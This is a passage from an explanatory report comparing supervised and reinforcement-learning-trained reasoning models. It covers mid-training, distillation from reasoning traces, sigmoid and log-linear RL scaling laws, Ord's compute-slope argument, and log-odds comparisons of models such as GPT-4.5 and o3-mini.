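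Zhang and colleagues then divided a fixed amount of compute between reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage of further next-token prediction on data similar to the later practice problems. Mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems slightly beyond the pretraining range. On the hardest problems, it was better to use most of the compute for reinforcement learning, but some mid-training still helped. Since mid-training is imitation, this is evidence for combining imitation with reinforcement learning. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the 1 percent threshold is not a rule for other models.

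Rahman and colleagues found that the right preparation can make reinforcement learning work in an ordinary language model where it would otherwise fail. They tested RLVR with few training problems, with wrong labels, and with rewards based on the model's own judgments. When trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off after 170 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is twice as large, gained 10.8 points, and its reward levelled off after 55 steps. Some of Qwen's larger gain probably came from learning the answer format, because it started as a base model. But Llama reached a perfect reward on its training problems sooner and still improved less on new ones, which suggests that it memorised the training problems.

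Llama's answers stayed more diverse than Qwen's, so a lack of variety did not cause the failure. However, Llama's reasoning often did not support its answers. To correct this, the researchers continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on explicit reasoning traces. RLVR then worked in all three settings where the base model had failed. SFT on only the final solutions to the same problems was not enough. Continued pretraining made fine-tuning on the traces more effective but could not replace it.

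The original Llama model failed only under weak supervision. With at least 512 problems and correct labels, it made meaningful progress too. Better preparation therefore made reinforcement learning less dependent on good data, and a comparison that uses plentiful, clean data may not show this benefit.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found in its experiments that a short post-training stage could not add missing retrieval and reasoning skills. Full fine-tuning worked only if it lasted about as long as pretraining, which effectively made it continued pretraining. The paper therefore recommends mixing reasoning examples into the pretraining data from early on. Following this advice will probably raise both the supervised model's score and the later gain from reinforcement learning.

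### A larger ordinary model or a smaller reasoning model

Someone with a fixed budget can also choose a larger model and skip the long reasoning. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, studied this choice for distillation. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B, answered the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. Neither group of students had any reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures the value of imitating long reasoning. These are the results for open-ended mathematics problems after training on 1.3 million general examples, in percent:

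| Parameters | Ordinary answers | Reasoning traces | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | +4.7 | 6% |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | +19.6 | 26% |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | +15.5 | 26% |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | +21.3 | 39% |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | +21.1 | 45% |

The gain in points barely changes between 7 and 14 billion parameters, while the share of errors removed keeps rising. Reasoning traces can lower the scores of very small models. After training on mathematics alone, traces lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score on these problems by 5.3 points and raised the 14-billion-parameter model's by 14.9.

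The comparison changes at equal compute, because reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers. The 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scores slightly higher than the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model. But if it writes seven times as many tokens, as is typical for open-ended tasks, and compute per token is proportional to model size, it uses about 3 × 7/14 = 1.5 times as much compute per answer. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth of the training compute.

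For a given amount of compute, the larger ordinary model was the better choice on most multiple-choice tests and whenever the reasoning model would have been very small. Reasoning models became competitive on open-ended tasks, and Boizard and colleagues find them the better choice there from 7 billion parameters upward. Their results are clearer for the compute used to answer than for training compute, where the paper is inconsistent. In one passage they write that no reasoning model of any size matched an ordinary model with equal training compute, but in another they claim that reasoning models have an advantage in training compute from 7 billion parameters.

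A developer can avoid much of the extra training compute by mixing ordinary answers with reasoning traces. Student models that trained on ordinary answers for the first three quarters of their examples and on reasoning traces for the last quarter kept most of the gain in open-ended mathematics.

Boizard and colleagues expect small models to do worse with reinforcement learning than with distillation, but they did not test this. They cite two comparisons by other groups. In DeepSeek's, on Qwen2.5-32B, distillation led by 13 points on average. In Mistral's, on a 24-billion-parameter model, it led by only 1.8 points (60.7 to 58.9). The two models are close in size, so the difference between these leads probably comes more from the teachers, tests and reinforcement learning recipes than from model size.

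## How the gap changes with reinforcement learning compute and over successive releases

A developer can also start from the same supervised model and train it with reinforcement learning for ten or a hundred times as long. If R₀ is the supervised model's score and R(C) is the score after RL compute C, the gap is R(C) − R₀. Researchers describe R(C) with two formulas, one in which the gap approaches a limit and another in which it grows by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute.

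### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, propose a sigmoid law, named after its S shape on a logarithmic compute scale:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

A is the score the model would approach with unlimited compute, so A − R₀ is the largest gap the run can produce. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the possible gain takes 81 times as much compute when B = 1 and 9 times as much when B = 2.

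In an invented case, a supervised model scores 0.30, its ceiling is 0.70, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the possible gain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 91% | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.70 |

The last tenfold increase costs 900,000 GPU-hours and adds only about 3 points.

Khatri's team tested the law in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on reasoning traces, so R₀ is the score of a supervised model that already reasons at length. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 of them to measure progress. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-back problem 16 times.

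The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours, and the scores in the second half landed close to the prediction. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, with B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. On that curve, the model had made 93 percent of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and 98 percent after 100,000. The second half added 3 points at most, so a forecast of no change would also have come close. But the test did rule out a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, which predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, whereas the run levelled off near 0.65.

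### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling applies to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues changed these one at a time:

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| 32 answers per problem instead of 16, same batch size | 2,936 | 0.595 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
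| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger starting model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Three repetitions of the standard run suggest an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so the number of answers per problem makes no clear difference. Longer answers and larger batches do seem to raise the ceiling, but they slow early progress. Each needs more than four times as much compute to reach half of its gain. A team that compares recipes in short runs could easily choose the one with the lower ceiling.

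Technical faults caused some of the ceilings. The program that generates answers and the program that updates the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the clipping rule with a more stable method of limiting updates also raised it substantially. However, removing these improvements one at a time from the finished recipe barely changed the ceiling and mainly reduced efficiency. Several faults together can apparently keep a run far below what its model could reach.

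This affects how to read limits that other studies have estimated. Ding's team found that reinforcement learning alone levelled off below long SFT on Qwen2.5-7B. That limit is specific to their recipe and problems, and a better recipe might have raised it. Khatri's curves may instead overstate the advantage of reinforcement learning, because they measure the gain over the particular SFT model they start from, and longer SFT might have produced a stronger model for the same money.

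### A line without a ceiling

The log-linear law leaves out the ceiling:

$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\text{lin}}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the supervised model's score, and each tenfold increase in compute beyond that adds 2.3 × B_lin to the score. The line can't fit the scores indefinitely, because it eventually rises above the maximum of 100 percent.

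The two laws can be impossible to tell apart over a limited range. In the invented case above, the scores at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours lie exactly on a straight line. A developer who stopped there and extended the line would predict 0.83 at a million hours, while the sigmoid gives 0.70. Shen and colleagues used the straight line in their chess experiments for this reason. They derive it as an approximation to the sigmoid before it flattens, and point out that nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably without a run long enough to approach it.

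Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports log-linear gains, for a reasoning model the company released in April 2026. Both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. Meta takes the parallel rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose too.

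The result from 16 attempts is weak evidence about coverage. Yue's team found that base models overtake reinforcement-trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 may be too few to show this. The straight line was measured on problems the model was training on. It shows that a large developer's run was still improving when Meta published its results, but not how much further it could improve.

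### Testing both laws beyond the fitted range

Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws by fitting both to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen3-14B runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They then continued the runs to step 350, by which point each had used nearly twice the compute of its first 200 steps.

Up to step 200, the straight line and the sigmoid were often almost identical. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added code flattened. The sigmoid predicted the flattened run's later scores on MATH-500, AIME and a planning test better than the straight line, which overshot them by a growing margin.

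The difference between the straight line and the sigmoid is easiest to see on AIME 2024, where doubling the compute for the run with code adds 6.6 points on the straight line but only one to two points on the sigmoid. The two runs may have had different outcomes because the run with code learned faster and was further along its curve. By step 200 it had reached 46 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 33 percent for the mathematics run.

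The fitted ceilings are much less certain than they appear from the curves. For the mathematics run, the best fit on LiveCodeBench has a ceiling of 100 percent and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, far outside the range the run covered. For the run with code, the LiveCodeBench ceiling is 48.5 percent with compute measured in GPU-hours but 38.0 percent with compute measured in training steps, so it is too sensitive to the choice of unit to be a useful forecast.

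Predictions were also less reliable outside mathematics. Khatri's team fitted their curves to held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, where progress is smoothest. A smooth curve on those problems does not guarantee a smooth curve on a different kind of test. In the team's runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early while the score on the held-out problems continued to rise.

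Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas from their model of strategy selection. In that model, either formula closely approximates the same learning process over a limited range of compute, so a good fit to either one is weak evidence about whether a ceiling is near.

### Training compute against longer answers

Extra compute can go into more reinforcement learning or longer answers. Ord, who had attributed most of the early gains of reasoning models to longer answers, compared the two uses in October 2025. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot AIME scores against each kind of compute, and a later chart from the o3 launch. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the o1 charts' compute axes, but Ord could still read their span from the logarithmic scale.

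| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, longer answers | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, more reinforcement learning | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, more reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The slope for reinforcement learning is about half the slope for longer answers. If answers that are m times as long bring the same gain as k times the RL compute, then

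$$\log m=\tfrac12\log k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\sqrt{k}$$

Ten times the RL compute then raises scores about as much as making answers three times as long. Ord checked this against OpenAI's charts of score by answer length. According to Khatri and colleagues, o3 had more than ten times the RL compute of o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 also shows a threefold difference in tokens, but Ord inferred GPT-5's RL compute from the pattern itself, so that comparison is not an independent check.

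Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute while it was a small part of that total. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 percent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord pointed to a chart from xAI suggesting that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Khatri and colleagues estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining.

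From these slopes, Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would need a million times more compute to match the gain that a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute once gave. This figure is fragile because it relies on a separate estimate that 100 times the pretraining compute gives the same gain as 1,000 times the inference compute, and because it uses the uncertain slope in an exponent. If the slope for reinforcement learning were 0.6 of the slope for longer answers instead of 0.5, the figure would fall from a million to 100,000.

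### Replies to the argument

Ord attributed the shallow slope to how little a model learns from each attempt, since it receives only one reward after generating thousands of tokens. A critic replied that this does not explain the slope by itself, because if reinforcement learning is less efficient than pretraining by a constant factor, the curve moves to the right on a logarithmic scale but keeps the same slope. The slope becomes shallower only if efficiency falls during training.

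As answers grow longer during training, scores can rise more slowly with compute. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the average answer grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. Compute per step grows with answer length, so total compute grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone halves the slope of score against the logarithm of compute. Ord accepted that longer answers could be a large part of the explanation.

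On this account, the slope depends partly on whether the developer penalises long thinking, as Meta did during Muse Spark's reinforcement learning. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again and improved further. A limited supply of training problems could also make the slope shallower, because a model learns less from each new attempt at problems it has already practised many times. More and better problems would help.

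Other critics questioned whether longer answers can replace reinforcement learning. They argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which further thinking stops helping, so a model without it could not catch up however long it ran. GPT-4o's small gain from majority voting supports this argument. Ord agreed that the training makes long reasoning useful, but repeated that someone has to pay for the long answers.

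The slopes are therefore best read as a comparison of two ways to improve a model that already reasons. They come from one company's charts of one type of test and may overstate the effect of training alone. If o1's answers got longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, part of the gain along the training curve came from the added length.

### Why a gap shrinks on an easy test

The comparisons so far use a fixed supervised model, the starting point of a reinforcement learning run. Between 2024 and 2026, developers also released better ordinary models alongside better reasoning models, which raises the question of whether the gap between them grew. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so a lead in percentage points shrinks as ordinary models approach that limit and understates the gap on easy tests.

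Log-odds avoid the hard limit. The odds of a score p are p/(1 − p), the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, and the gap between two scores is the difference between the logarithms of their odds:

$$\Delta_{\text{log-odds}}=\ln\frac{p_R}{1-p_R}-\ln\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}$$

p_R is the reasoning model's score and p_S the comparison model's. A rise from 40 to 80 percent multiplies the odds by 6, and so does a rise from 90 to 98.2 percent. Both are a gap of 1.8 in log-odds, although one is 40 points and the other 8.

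Log-odds also fit the sigmoid law, which reduces to a straight line in log-odds against the logarithm of compute, with slope B, when R₀ = 0 and A = 1. On OpenAI's training charts, as Ord read them, each tenfold increase in RL compute added about 0.7 to the log-odds for o1 alone and about 0.8 over the longer range that includes o3. Another gain of 0.8 would raise o3's score from 88 to only 94 percent, so constant progress in log-odds would look like a sharp slowdown in the percentage score.

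Log-odds do not repair every problem with a nearly solved test. If some of its questions have wrong answers in the key, even a perfect model will stop short of 100 percent. Small changes near the top also turn into large differences in log-odds. For a test of N problems with one answer each, the standard error of a score in log-odds is roughly

$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 30 problems, this is 0.37 at a score of 50 percent and 0.61 at 90 percent.

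### Reasoning models against the last large ordinary ones

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as the company's largest and best chat model, one that draws on broader pretraining "without reasoning". It is the closest thing to a test of whether a very large non-reasoning model can match reasoning models. Fortune (2025) reported that many early users found it weaker than o1, o3-mini and R1 in mathematics, coding and logic.

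*GPT 4.5 Released*, a blog post by Helicone, which sells tools for monitoring language models, repeats OpenAI's scores for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The table lists these scores beside the pairs from DeepSeek's report. SWE-Lancer Diamond measures performance on freelance software jobs.

| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Test | Ordinary (%) | Reasoning (%) | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
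|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 79.2 | +69.9 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | +40.6 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | +7.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3-mini | AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 87.3 | +50.6 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3-mini | GPQA Diamond | 71.4 | 79.7 | +8.3 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 38.0 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +0.9 |
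| GPT-4.5 and o3-mini | SWE-Lancer Diamond | 32.6 | 10.8 | −21.8 | −1.4 |

R1's lead over V3 is almost six times as large on AIME as on MATH-500 in percentage points, but only about a third larger in log-odds. Most of the apparent difference arises because MATH-500 is easy. o3-mini's small lead on GPQA Diamond is also small in log-odds, so its size can't be explained by the test being nearly solved.

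GPT-4.5 and o3-mini differ in much more than their reasoning training. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, but outside experts quoted by Fortune guessed 4 to 5 trillion parameters, while o3-mini is, as its name suggests, a small model. The comparison is therefore between a large model with broad knowledge and a small one trained to reason. In competition mathematics, o3-mini scored much higher. GPT-4.5 was well ahead on SWE-Lancer and led by 4 points on a multilingual knowledge test. The SWE-bench result is harder to interpret because it also depends on the agent software.

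OpenAI's AIME gap fell from 3.6 log-odds between GPT-4o and o1 to 2.5 between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini. GPT-4.5 gained 1.7 over GPT-4o, while o3-mini gained only 0.6 over o1. With 30 problems, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 1.0 if the errors are independent, so the narrowing could be due to chance. A larger and better pretrained ordinary model would probably close some of the gap anyway.

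After GPT-4.5, OpenAI released another model without reasoning, GPT-4.1, although *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* had suggested at GPT-4.5's release that it might be the last. GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, which is 17 points above GPT-4.5 and only 6 below o3-mini. The gap with o3-mini on software repair therefore shrank from 0.9 to 0.3 in log-odds, entirely because the model without reasoning improved. If GPT-4.1 learned from answers written by reasoning models, some of that improvement would itself come from reinforcement learning.

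A very hard test can make a gap look small, just as an easy one can. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* cites independent tests on FrontierMath, a set of original expert-level problems, where GPT-4.1 solved 5.5 percent and o3-mini at its high setting solved 11 percent. The reasoning model solved twice as many problems, but its lead is only 5.5 points. On GPQA Diamond, where the same testers measured 67 percent for GPT-4.1, o3-mini leads by 13 points. In log-odds, which allow for the difficulty of the tests, the two gaps are nearly the same size, at about 0.8 on FrontierMath and 0.7 on GPQA Diamond.

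### The missing counterpart at the frontier

All of these pairs date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept them in its API, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Outsiders can measure the gap for a leading 2026 model only if its developer publishes a version with the same pretraining whose training stopped after SFT, or that version's scores.

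Even GPT-4.5 does not meet this standard, because ordinary chat models have usually had some reinforcement learning too. OpenAI hinted that it might later build a reasoning model on GPT-4.5. Comparing those two models would at least have held pretraining fixed.

Many current models can answer with or without long thinking. If both modes use the same weights, both have been through the same reinforcement learning, so the mode without long thinking is not a supervised baseline. The difference between the modes is only the gain from writing longer answers. It leaves out whatever reinforcement learning added at equal length, and in that respect it understates the full gap. Alibaba, for example, added the mode without long thinking to Qwen3-32B only after the reinforcement learning for reasoning.

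Comparing a model's quick and thinking modes can also overstate the gap, because a developer may tune the quick mode for speed and tone and leave it worse at mathematics than a good supervised model would be. OpenAI's ChatGPT offers "Instant" and "Thinking" versions. The February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant was meant to make answers more measured and put important information first. The names don't show whether the two versions share weights, so the difference between them could come from separate training as well as answer length.

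A developer could report the gap without releasing another model by publishing scores for intermediate versions, as DeepSeek did for R1. If a developer did this for a leading model in 2026 and included the answer length and RL compute at each stage, outside researchers would have direct measurements of most of what they now have to infer by comparing models.
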